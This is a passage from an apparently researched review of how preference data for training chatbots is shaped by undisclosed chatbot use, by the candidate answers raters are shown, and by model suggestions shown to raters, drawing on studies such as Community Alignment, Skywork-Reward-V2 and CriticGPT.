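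An analyst can use word counts to estimate how much of a dataset chatbots wrote, even when no single text looks suspicious. Chatbots use some words much more often than people do, so the analyst can compare how often those words appear before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The correction formula for detectors also works here, with a word's rate in human text as the false positive rate and its rate in chatbot text as the sensitivity. Suppose a word appeared in 1% of texts before ChatGPT, appears in 11% of a chatbot's texts, and now appears in 2% of a dataset. The formula then gives an estimate of 10% chatbot text. But Abdulhai and colleagues cite research finding that people have begun to pick up chatbots' language, even in speech. If the human rate has risen to 1.5%, the estimate falls to about 5%. A shift in topic or an update to the chatbot would also change the estimate.

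This method is hard to apply to OpenAssistant and Dolly because both began after ChatGPT came out. Neither has an earlier batch by the same contributors from which to estimate the rate in human-written text, and a baseline from another source would differ in subject and style.

### Audits of preference labels

Recent audits of preference datasets have looked for bad labels, not for undisclosed use of models. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined HH-RLHF, a set of about 160,000 comparisons released by Anthropic in 2022. The method measures how well a record's label fits the labels of similar records. It flagged the 8,500 most unusual records, and a language model then compared nearly all of them with the similar record that most contradicted each one. The model confirmed a contradiction in 41% of these pairs. It found the flagged record at fault in 32.4% of cases, compared with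 14.9% for records chosen at random. In some flagged records, the rater had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal.

HH-RLHF came out before ChatGPT, so most of these contradictions probably reflect human error or disagreement. Labels copied from a chatbot would be harder to find this way because a chatbot tends to judge similar cases alike. Removing inconsistent labels could therefore increase the chatbot's share of those that remain. Suppose a chatbot supplied 10% of the labels, and the audit removes 15% of the human labels but only 2% of the copied ones. The chatbot's share rises to 11.4%, just enough to reverse the order of the two replies about the £400 loan.

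Dropping whole raters for inconsistency carries the same risk and can change the data a great deal. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A rater who copied every answer from a chatbot might easily pass that filter.

Outsiders can run these audits only on open data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that few tools exist even for checking whether a commercial model's behaviour matches the instructions its raters received.

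### How a chatbot changes what people write

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied what happens to an opinion when a chatbot writes it up. They asked 100 Prolific participants to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to work without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the second group had it write much of the essay, and the rest used it lightly or not at all.

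The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among the heavy users than among people working without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of unaided essays were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else. A contributor who was similarly satisfied would have little reason not to submit a chatbot's answer to a training dataset.

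The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm view may have been more willing to let it write the essay, which would explain some of the neutrality. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which side each essay took.

A second experiment avoids the problem of choice. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three models revise the same drafts that the students had revised themselves. The models changed far more than the students had and pushed the essays towards support for self-driving cars, so chatbots don't always make writing more neutral. Even when asked to fix only the grammar, the models could alter the argument. One student had written that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons", but Claude Haiku's version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh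 the benefits.

Even light editing is therefore a concern. OpenAssistant's rule permitted edited ChatGPT text, and the study of donated chat logs did not count a submission as assisted if ChatGPT only polished the worker's wording, though some of that polishing may have changed the worker's meaning.

When a model writes a review, the score can change too. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified 21% of about 75,000 peer reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had one human-written and one model-written review. The model-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones, and were more than twice as likely to comment on reproducibility. Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences in the papers' quality can't explain the gap. However, reviewers who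 have a chatbot write their reviews might be more generous to begin with, which could explain it.

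## Studies of the candidate responses raters choose between

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, and a language model usually wrote all of them. Even if a rater works alone and answers honestly, the label reflects their judgment only on the points where those answers differ. If every reply to a grieving user is secular, the labels can't show whether some people would have preferred a reply that drew on their faith.

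### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose that raters care about two qualities of a reply:

r = w₁ · clarity + w₂ · stance

The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much each quality matters to raters. For the question about the £400 loan, the stance is +1 if a reply treats the money as a debt to repay by a set date, and −1 if it treats the money as family help that the user can repay whenever they are able. So w₂ is positive if raters favour the first view and negative if they favour the second.

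Say that answer A scores 3 for clarity and answer B scores 2, and that both take the stance +1. The difference in reward is:

r(A) − r(B) = w₁ · (3 − 2) + w₂ · (1 − 1) = w₁

If w₁ is 1, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 73% of raters choose A, whatever the value of w₂. More labels on pairs like this would make the estimate of w₁ more precise but would not help estimate w₂. Comparing A with an answer C that is equally clear but takes the stance −1 would help, because r(A) − r(C) is 2w₂. Raters would choose A over C 73% of the time if w₂ is 0.5 and 27% of the time if it is −0.5, and a few dozen labels would be enough to tell these two values apart.

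The stance must cancel in every pair for w₂ to stay completely hidden. If it varies within pairs on other prompts, the reward model may learn w₂ from those pairs and apply it to this prompt. But the variation doesn't help the model learn w₂ if every reply with stance −1 is also badly written.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a general version for linear rewards. Its bound on the error in the learned weights shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. But the bound measures error only along directions in which the compared answers differ, weighting each direction by the average squared difference. If the stance never differs, its weight is zero, and the bound doesn't limit the error in w₂. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the same is true of reward models for chatbots,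 whose scores are meaningful only for features that similar training comparisons connect.

A real reward model still returns a score when the labels don't determine w₂, and part of that score comes from the language model it started as. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They then had each model score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. Closing most of the gap took about 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models that started from a third model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. The experiment didn't vary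 the candidate responses, so it can't show how much of the gap came from responses that were too alike.

### What 15,000 people chose

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers differ enough to reveal what people value in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The prompts were everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or with talking to one's mother.

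The analysis used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. Each participant saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose one of four short answers to each. The researchers had picked three model-written answers to represent the two ends of a scale and a balanced position between them. Llama 3.3 wrote the fourth without any instruction about values.

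The researchers scored each choice from 0 (traditional or survival) to 1 (secular-rational or self-expression) and averaged each person's choices. In every country, the averages centred near the middle and spread widely in all directions. They were distributed similarly across the five countries, so most of the variation was between people in the same country.

Next, 21 language models answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer each reply fell on. In English, the models' scores were almost all in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, which contained only 41% of the participants' scores. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, the usual number in preference collection, 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival answer. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival answers.

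The 41% figure probably overstates how badly the models' answers suit people, because the main analysis excluded every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, all above the 25% expected by chance. Including those cases shifts the human scores towards self-expression, although many people in each country still lean towards survival values. Scores on the traditional–secular scale stay balanced.

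Chance also accounts for some of the spread between people. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned these two scales, roughly seven per scale, and removing the default answers leaves a typical American with about three choices per scale. Someone who made three random choices among the other answers would average one third or less, or two thirds or more, about 75% of the time. This problem doesn't affect the group average. When people chose among the three selected answers, they leaned traditional about as often as secular, but the models seldom offered anything traditional.

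The study also compares what people choose with what models write. It did not ask participants to answer the prompts themselves, and people planning a friend's holiday might not mention religion or economic security either. This matters little for preference data, where the concern is whether raters are offered an answer that some of them would choose.

### Negatively-correlated sampling

Developers normally sample the candidates independently, so they can all be the model's most common kind of answer. Zhang and colleagues propose negatively-correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes similar ones less likely. They do this by prompting one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" all at once.

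One example is the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four independent answers from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new prompt, one answer suggested spending five minutes on the task first, and another said that slowing down for a conversation was valuable in itself. A rater's choice between those two shows something about what the rater wants from a chatbot. Although the prompt did not mention traditional or survival values, the share of answer sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60% across models, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

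To test whether this improves training, Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM, an open dataset in which 1,500 raters talked with 21 models, often about values, and varied the candidate answers. A judge based on GPT-4o picked the answer in each set that best fitted one fixed value, and the researchers trained a model on those choices. The same judge then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. A 50% win rate means training had no effect. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B after fine-tuning on the chosen answers and direct preference optimisation.

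| Value the labels favoured | Llama, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | Llama, negatively-correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

When the candidate answers were independent, training on thousands of labels favouring traditional values left the model about as traditional as before. If the judge found two candidates equally traditional, the researchers broke the tie at random, so those labels carried no information about the value. This is an example of w₂ cancelling. Even secular-rational values, which the models already favoured, were hard to teach without a contrasting answer.

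The researchers also tried a smaller Llama model and three other ways of training or prompting. Negatively correlated answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 combinations. The exception was the smaller model when its prompt contained ten examples of answers favouring survival values and it received no further training. It won 42.8% of comparisons with negatively correlated examples, compared with 49.4% with examples from the 21 models.

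Using a model as the rater isolates the effect of the candidates, because the labels and the final test follow the same standard. Errors in the judge's idea of "traditional" therefore matter little to the comparison. But human raters are less consistent and respond to length, tone and accuracy as well, so their labels would probably teach a value more slowly. Zhang and colleagues tested only two value scales, so they consider the benefit of their method less firmly established than the failure of independent sampling.

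They used the method to build Community Alignment, an open preference dataset. For it, 3,603 people in the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, each time choosing among four answers. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers separate disagreement between raters from differences between prompts. Raters explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

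A data-labelling company supplied the raters and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. The researchers removed more than 350 for failing quality or performance checks, and treated suspected AI use in written explanations as a reason for removal. All raters needed some English, even those who judged answers in Hindi or Portuguese, so the dataset excludes people who speak no English.

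Llama 3.3 wrote every candidate in Community Alignment, so the choice, though wider, is limited to the differences Llama produces when asked for "diverse values". The prompt can also produce answers that promote a value the user hadn't raised. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that answers in this dataset that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than others, after adjusting for length. Raters may care little about sustainability, or they may dislike hearing about it when they asked for something else.

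### Other ways to widen the choice

Using several models is the most obvious alternative, and the PRISM results suggest that it helps a little. In the table, moving from one model to 21 raised the win rate by one to three percentage points. Movva and colleagues offer an explanation, based on using a neural network to find the features on which paired answers differ. Their method requires no labels, so a developer can run the same check before paying any raters. PRISM's answers differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model refused to engage. Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether an answer offered concrete steps or advice about attitude. PRISM's raters had the same instruction to discuss their values, but they often had to choose between an answer about abortion and a polite refusal to discuss it.

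Researchers disagree about how similar different companies' models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models converge on the same answers to open-ended prompts, and its main example was a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the request 50 times with each of 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the models also produced many rarer images. Time was also one of the least varied of 12 topics. They also showed that pairs of answers to the same prompt get high similarity scores even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the original study's threshold for near-identical answers. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Neither study collected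 human answers for comparison.

This criticism applies less to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, who classified answers by the values they expressed rather than by a similarity score.

Zhang and colleagues found that raising a model's temperature, which makes its wording more random, did not reliably widen the range of values in its answers. Random wording can turn "Of course!" into "Absolutely!" without changing what the answer recommends. *Artificial Hivemind* found that another sampling method, min-p, slightly reduced extreme repetition but left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p doesn't increase diversity, so its failure shows little about other methods. In their tests, changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, which supports the approach behind Community Alignment.

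People can also write the candidates. One dataset that Movva and colleagues examined pairs Reddit comments and uses other users' votes as labels. In 18% of pairs, one comment offered personal stories or encouragement and the other gave practical guidance. In 11%, one comment made a joke instead of giving advice. Two chatbot replies seldom differ in these ways. Reddit's voters tended to favour jokes and informal language, while raters in PRISM and HH-RLHF disliked them. The voters and raters differed in more than the answers they saw, so this comparison can't show that human-written candidates changed anyone's choice. Those candidates did make it possible to measure a preference for personal stories. However, human writing is expensive, and some of the text a developer buys as human-written may come from a chatbot.

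Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller version with about 200 people per country. Participants could describe a better answer if none of those offered suited them, and everyone wrote their preferred answers to four more prompts. The researchers used these texts to choose which value scales to study. A developer could similarly ask a small group to write answers, identify what the model's candidate responses lack, and then have the model generate responses that include it at scale.

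Editing is another way for a rater to add an option. If the rater changes "I'll pay you back by the 30th" to "I'll pay you back when I can" and prefers the new version, the two replies differ almost only in stance, so they test w₂ more cleanly than two separately written replies would. But the rater has to notice what is missing and take the time to fix it, and no experiment on this approach appears to have measured how much it widens the range of values. Writing a reason takes less effort than editing. *From Weights to Words* (2026) collects written reasons because a choice between two answers carries so little information. For example, a rater can write that both replies are too formal for a message to a sister, which a click can't express. The developer still has to turn that comment into a new candidate before anyone can compare it with the others.

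A "none of these" option would at least record that the candidates fell short, which ordinary comparisons can't do because they depend only on the difference in reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each answer has an average reward and a spread around it. It proves that determining both requires more than comparisons, and that judging each answer against two fixed standards is enough. Raters could, for example, say whether each answer is acceptable and whether it is excellent.

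Existing versions of the option are narrower. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) lets raters mark both responses as invalid, but only for egregious problems such as ignoring the instructions. If both answers merely could be better, raters must still pick one. The annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could choose "both bad / cannot judge", which doesn't distinguish rejecting both responses from being unable to judge them. Neither form gives raters a clear way to report that two competent answers are equally out of step with their values. A broader option would show the developer that raters rejected both A and B, but not whether they objected to the stance on family debts or to the writing.

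### Candidates from the model in training

Many researchers would object that the best candidates are answers written by the model being trained, known as on-policy data. Labels on these answers indicate which of the model's own habits to keep. Labels on text from other sources may teach it to rank answers it would never have written, while leaving its own mistakes uncorrected. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) gives this mismatch as the usual reason for sampling from the model during training. But the model changes as it learns, so developers need to keep generating and labeling new answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the developer generates one batch from the current model and mixes it with older data.

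Experiments partly support the objection. In *3D-Properties* (2024), a model learned mathematics best when both the chosen and the rejected solutions were its own, but the outside data was weak because its rejected solutions came from an older, less capable model. *InCo-DPO* (2025) used better outside data. A model with little previous tuning did better with answers from a much stronger model than with its own, while Llama and Gemma models that had already been through full chat training did better with their own. A developer refining a finished chatbot is closer to the second case.

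These experiments measured mathematical skill and general answer quality, where the developer wants to correct the model's own errors. Finding out which values users want a chatbot to express is a different task, and the table above comes close to testing it directly. In the first column, Llama 3.3 70B trained on labels for its own answers and barely moved towards traditional values. Labels for the negatively-correlated answers, which Llama 3.3 70B also wrote but under a different prompt, raised the win rate from 49.8% to 81.6%. A developer can therefore get contrasting answers from the same model, although it would rarely have written some of them without being prompted to.

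Rare answers can eventually turn up in on-policy data, but collecting enough of them takes many labels. If 15% of sets of four answers contain a traditional answer, and each answer has the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance is about 4%. Two random answers then differ on this point in 7.7% of pairs, so a developer would need 13 times as many labels to get the same number of contrasts as from pairs designed to differ. On prompts where the model never writes a traditional answer, collecting more labels would not produce any contrasts.

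Reusing an open dataset does have the weakness described in the on-policy argument. In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, raters see Llama's usual answer alongside three deliberately different ones, so they judge both what the model already does and what it could do. Another company's chatbot answers differently and makes different mistakes. To cover those, its developer would have to generate new candidates, both usual and contrasting, and pay people to judge them.

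## Experiments that show raters a model's suggestion before they judge

In these experiments, researchers show some raters a model's suggestion, such as a proposed label, a list of faults or a fact-check, and withhold it from others. They don't have this control when workers hide their chatbot use. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used labels proposed by GPT-4 as the suggestions. Of the labels GPT-4 picked, 40% were also chosen by a majority of raters working alone, compared with 81–87% when raters could see GPT-4's picks.

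### Proposed labels

The 410 participants came from Prolific. Most of them read excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccine decisions during the pandemic, and marked which of 20 themes applied, such as "Family & Friends" or "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's labels as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form, and could ignore them. Participants found the labels about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the labels came from AI.

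Majority voting makes the shift look larger than the change in any one rater. If each rater's chance of choosing a label rises from 45% to 70%, the chance that at least three of five choose it rises from 41% to 84%.

Raters spent 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the increase came from an extra question about whether the suggestions were useful. Assisted raters said they felt more confident and understood the task better, but they failed the comprehension checks about as often as unassisted raters.

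Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4's labels against both sets of human labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of GPT-4's labels that were in the human set with the share of the human labels that GPT-4 found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Its labels were the same both times, so the entire gain came from the change in the human labels. For example, people working alone found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while people who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19.

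Some of those 15 extra labels may be correct, since raters can easily overlook one theme out of 20 and a suggestion can remind them of it. The experiment can't distinguish reminders from deference, because the researchers didn't include any suggestions that they knew were wrong.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures, some deliberately wrong, against tables from company reports. The researchers chose every figure but attributed it on screen to "the AI". They measured undercorrection, the share of wrong suggestions that a person accepts, and overcorrection, the share of right suggestions that a person rejects. People caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. Those who liked AI accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy made no clear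 difference, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions in a row.

People rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, when they had to type in the correct figure to reject one. A rating form could have the same effect if raters can accept the model's label with one click but must write a reason to overrule it. However, everyone in this study saw suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the errors people missed they would also have made without suggestions.

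### The case for assistance

The best evidence that a model can help people label preferences comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Skywork AI built a dataset of 40 million response pairs, and trained annotators carefully checked a small part of it. The researchers then had the checked pairs relabelled in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the checked ones.

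| How the pair was labelled again | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| People working with a model | 87% | 77% |
| People and a model, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

Working with a model raised people's agreement by six points on objective pairs and by one point on subjective pairs. About three quarters of the dataset is objective, so the average gain over all pairs would be nearly five points, which would obscure the small gain on subjective pairs.

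The system adds as many as eight retrieved examples to the model's prompt, each a similar pair that annotators had already labelled. These examples improved results by another six points on objective pairs and seven on subjective ones, so most of the improvement on subjective pairs came from showing the model what people had chosen before.

The team's method of making the reference labels favours the assisted conditions. For each pair, annotators saw and could edit a model-written account of what a good answer needed and a model-written guideline for judging it. They could consult search engines and chatbots such as GPT-4o and Claude, but had to make the final decision themselves. For objective pairs, the team often had a model judge each answer in advance.

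When annotators adopt a model's suggestions, their agreement can rise without anyone judging better. Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A, a model suggests A, and assisted annotators adopt the suggestion 30% of the time and otherwise choose as they would have unaided. An assisted annotator then picks A 72% of the time. A reference label from one assisted annotator would match an unaided annotator's choice 54% of the time and a second assisted annotator's choice 60% of the time.

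This matters less for objective pairs, because annotators had to check facts with a search engine, and two people who find the right answer should agree. On subjective pairs, a bias of even one point would cancel the benefit of working with a model. The retrieved examples have a similar problem, since they come from the same set of checked labels and could pass on its annotators' habits. Fewer than 20 annotators took part, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that having them follow set guidelines may miss minority preferences.

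In a second test, which didn't depend on the checked labels, the researchers trained reward models on data that people had filtered with different amounts of help, then averaged the models' scores on public benchmarks. The starting model scored 71.0. Filtering by people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4, adding the model-written guidelines raised it to 72.1, and also allowing search engines and chatbots raised it to 74.2. Assistance made the data more useful by this measure. But models or automatic rules produced most of the benchmarks' labels, so a higher score is weak evidence that a reward model better matches what people like.

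People still contributed something the models lacked. A version of the process without human labels to guide it reached 74.5 after eight rounds, compared with 83.0 for the full version.

### Critiques and fact-checks

OpenAI tested a different form of help, in which a model points out faults and the rater makes the judgment. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to find flaws in summaries. One summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique identified the setting as a video game, which a reader could confirm from the text. People who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws, and the improvement was as large for summaries that someone had written to mislead.

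Most of the flaws that assisted people reported came from the model. They used about as many model critiques as unaided people found flaws, which implies that they added only about half as many flaws of their own as unaided people found. The model may have already listed the obvious flaws, or assisted people may have searched less hard.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied how contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data reviewed computer code. Their model, CriticGPT, caught more bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors typically spent 50 minutes on each review. When a contractor's form came pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments, the contractor and model together caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they helped mainly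 by removing the model's mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, and the company had begun work on adding such critics to its RLHF labelling.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warned that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model, which would defeat the purpose of having them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from the same company, tested this in a fact-checking experiment. Prolific raters were given sentences written by Google's Gemini, and the experiment varied how much of an AI fact-checker's work they saw. The figures are for the sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

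Without help, raters were right 71.3% of the time on sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly and 61.5% of the time on those it had judged incorrectly. Among raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict, accuracy rose to 86% on the first group of sentences but fell well below 61.5% on the second. Among those who saw only its search results and quotations from web pages, accuracy rose to 79.3% on the first group and did not fall on the second, where it was 64.0%. Raters who saw arguments for both verdicts did no better than raters without help, perhaps because there was so much to read.

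In a later round, after practice had raised raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%, the evidence no longer detectably helped. Showing everything, including the verdict and the fact-checker's confidence, made them less accurate. Two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found it hard to help people who could see the output of an AI that was right most of the time. The early OpenAI results are still evidence that models find faults people miss, but a team that adds a verdict to the evidence can lose the benefit.

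### Sending only some items to people

A developer can also let a model label the easy items and send the rest to people. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict. They measured confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. Confidence was 62% or lower on 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On those 280, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time.

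| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| Fact-checker alone | 87.7% |
| Fact-checker, with unaided people on the 280 | 89.3% |
| Fact-checker, with people who saw its evidence on the 280 | 91.3% |

The last step may be partly due to practice, since many of the people who saw the evidence had done the task before. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they scored, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

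Routing works here because the fact-checker's confidence tracks its accuracy. For a preference, high confidence shows only that the model gives the same answer consistently. In the example of the two replies about the £400 loan, 55% of people prefer B, but a model picks A 90% of the time. Its confidence would be about 90%, so the dataset would record A without a person ever judging the pair. A developer could detect such errors by sending people a random sample of the pairs on which the model is confident, as well as the pairs on which it is uncertain.

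Liu and colleagues compared their reward model with human-checked labels, found the pairs it got wrong, and selected similar pairs for new labels. This could reveal preferences that the model was confident about but had wrong. But they also gave annotators the objective and uncontroversial pairs first, and discarded pairs that an annotator could not decide. That saves money, but it directs human effort away from the questions only people can answer.

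### Checking a fact and choosing the better answer

In the loan example, the rater might see the critique that B contains no message to send. The rater can quickly confirm this and still prefer B, because the user may want advice more than a script. The label then still reflects the rater's judgment. If the rater instead sees a verdict that A is better and goes along with it, the rater's own priorities don't affect the label.

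The evidence supports the first kind of help fairly well. In the studies of code, summaries and factual claims, people did better when a model pointed them to something they could verify. There is little sign that the second kind helps, and the closest is the one-point gain on Skywork's subjective pairs. As Jain and colleagues put it, people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences.

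It is less certain that people are easier to sway on preferences than on facts. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest they might be, because people often form preferences on the spot from cues around them, especially on questions of value, and a suggested label is a strong cue. The large shift in the New York experiment fits this explanation, but choosing themes for an excerpt is interpretation rather than preference, and no group did a factual task for comparison. People also deferred to wrong verdicts in the fact-checking experiment.

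The closest test on real preference labels used simulated driving. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), some participants first watched a video of a car driving safely, while others watched a car drift across lanes and crash. Everyone then compared pairs of short drives. The two groups' preferences differed significantly, even though no one had suggested an answer to them. The effect may be smaller on ordinary comparisons, because the researchers designed these pairs so that people's views of the car's abilities would affect their choices.

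### Randomising the suggestion

None of these experiments randomly varied which of two chatbot replies a model recommended, but a developer could do so cheaply. For each rater and pair, the software would toss a coin and display "The model prefers A" or "The model prefers B", whatever the model really thinks. The suggestion then carries no information about quality, and any difference it makes is pure influence:

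s = P(rater picks A, told A) − P(rater picks A, told B)

Suppose that raters pick A 61.5% of the time when the model suggests A and 31.5% when it suggests B. The difference, s, is 0.30. If raters always either adopt the suggestion outright or ignore it, they adopt it 30% of the time and judge for themselves the other 70%, so their own preference for A is 0.315 / 0.70, or 45%. In normal use, s corresponds to ε in the mixture formula, and 30% is well above the 11% at which the loan pair flips to A.

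A third group that sees no suggestion provides a check on the simple model, which fits if this group picks A 45% of the time. If the group picks A 55% of the time, suggestions for B sway raters more than suggestions for A do, and a single value of s is misleading. With about 700 independent labels in each of the two suggestion groups, the margin of error on s is about five percentage points. The developer should keep these labels out of the training data.

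A suggestion without reasons may persuade raters less than one with reasons, so the developer could also have the model write a critique favouring the answer chosen by the coin flip. Raters might notice absurd recommendations and stop trusting the tool, which would make the measured s too low, though the three wrong suggestions at the start of the emissions study did not have that effect. Measuring s separately for close and clear pairs would help, because a suggestion probably has most influence when the rater is undecided.

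A developer can also record the rater's choice before the suggestion appears and again afterwards, then count how often raters switch. The model's suggestion for that pair can't influence the first label. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI advice, so the number of switches would understate how much a suggestion sways raters who see it from the start.

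## Panel and laboratory studies of how chatbot use changes raters' standards

Raters who choose before seeing any AI suggestion may still have read hundreds of chatbot replies in the preceding weeks. The exposure hypothesis is that daily chatbot users come to treat a chatbot's usual length, tone, layout and caution as marks of a good answer, and then reward answers that have them. One of the theoretical models of repeated training described earlier assumes this kind of drift. No published experiment appears to have tested the hypothesis directly, though several have tested parts of it.

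### What the hypothesis predicts

Four observations together would make a strong case for it:

- The same people choose differently between the same answers after a period of heavy chatbot use.
- Their choices move towards the features of the chatbot they used. A general rise in strictness would not count.
- People who used no chatbot, or one with a different style, do not change in the same way over the same period.
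- The change outlasts the chat and extends to prompts the person never discussed with a chatbot.

Comparing heavy and light users at one moment can't establish whether chatbot use changes raters' standards. Suppose 60% of daily users prefer a bulleted answer to a plain one, compared with 50% of occasional users. Daily use could have changed people's taste, but the same gap could arise if people who already liked bullet points enjoyed chatbots more and so used them more, or if age or occupation affected both chatbot use and formatting preferences.

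The existing comparisons are also mixed. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) found that people who use AI writing tools every day are more comfortable reading generated text than less frequent users, and that frequent users trust it more. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), frequent users thought better of AI writing's efficiency and logic, but frequency of use was not significantly linked to opinions of its creativity or its style, which is the quality that matters most here.

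Heavy use may also teach people to recognise chatbot text without making them like it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), frequent users detected AI-generated text accurately and mentioned vocabulary most often as a clue. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found no advantage for frequent users. A rater who recognises the style might score it higher for seeming professional or lower for seeming machine-made.

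### The same people two years apart

Following the same people over time removes some of these problems. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to the people who had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset in November 2023. In September 2025, 530 of the original 1,500, from 52 countries, took part again. Daily users had risen from 5.3% to 32.3% of this group, and those who had never used a language model had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. About three quarters used chatbots more often than before.

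In 2023, each participant wrote two to five sentences describing how an AI system should behave. Two years later, the researchers showed participants their own descriptions, and 92% agreed that the description still held. Just under half edited it, usually lightly. The researchers then used a language model to extract specific wishes from the old and new versions, and grouped similar ones. Only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

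This is evidence against a large change in what people say they want. But people who see their own earlier statement may approve it to be consistent, when they might have written something different without seeing it. The statements are also general. Someone who asked for "concise" answers in 2023 may have meant 50 words then and 150 now, so they would choose a different answer even though the statement still holds.

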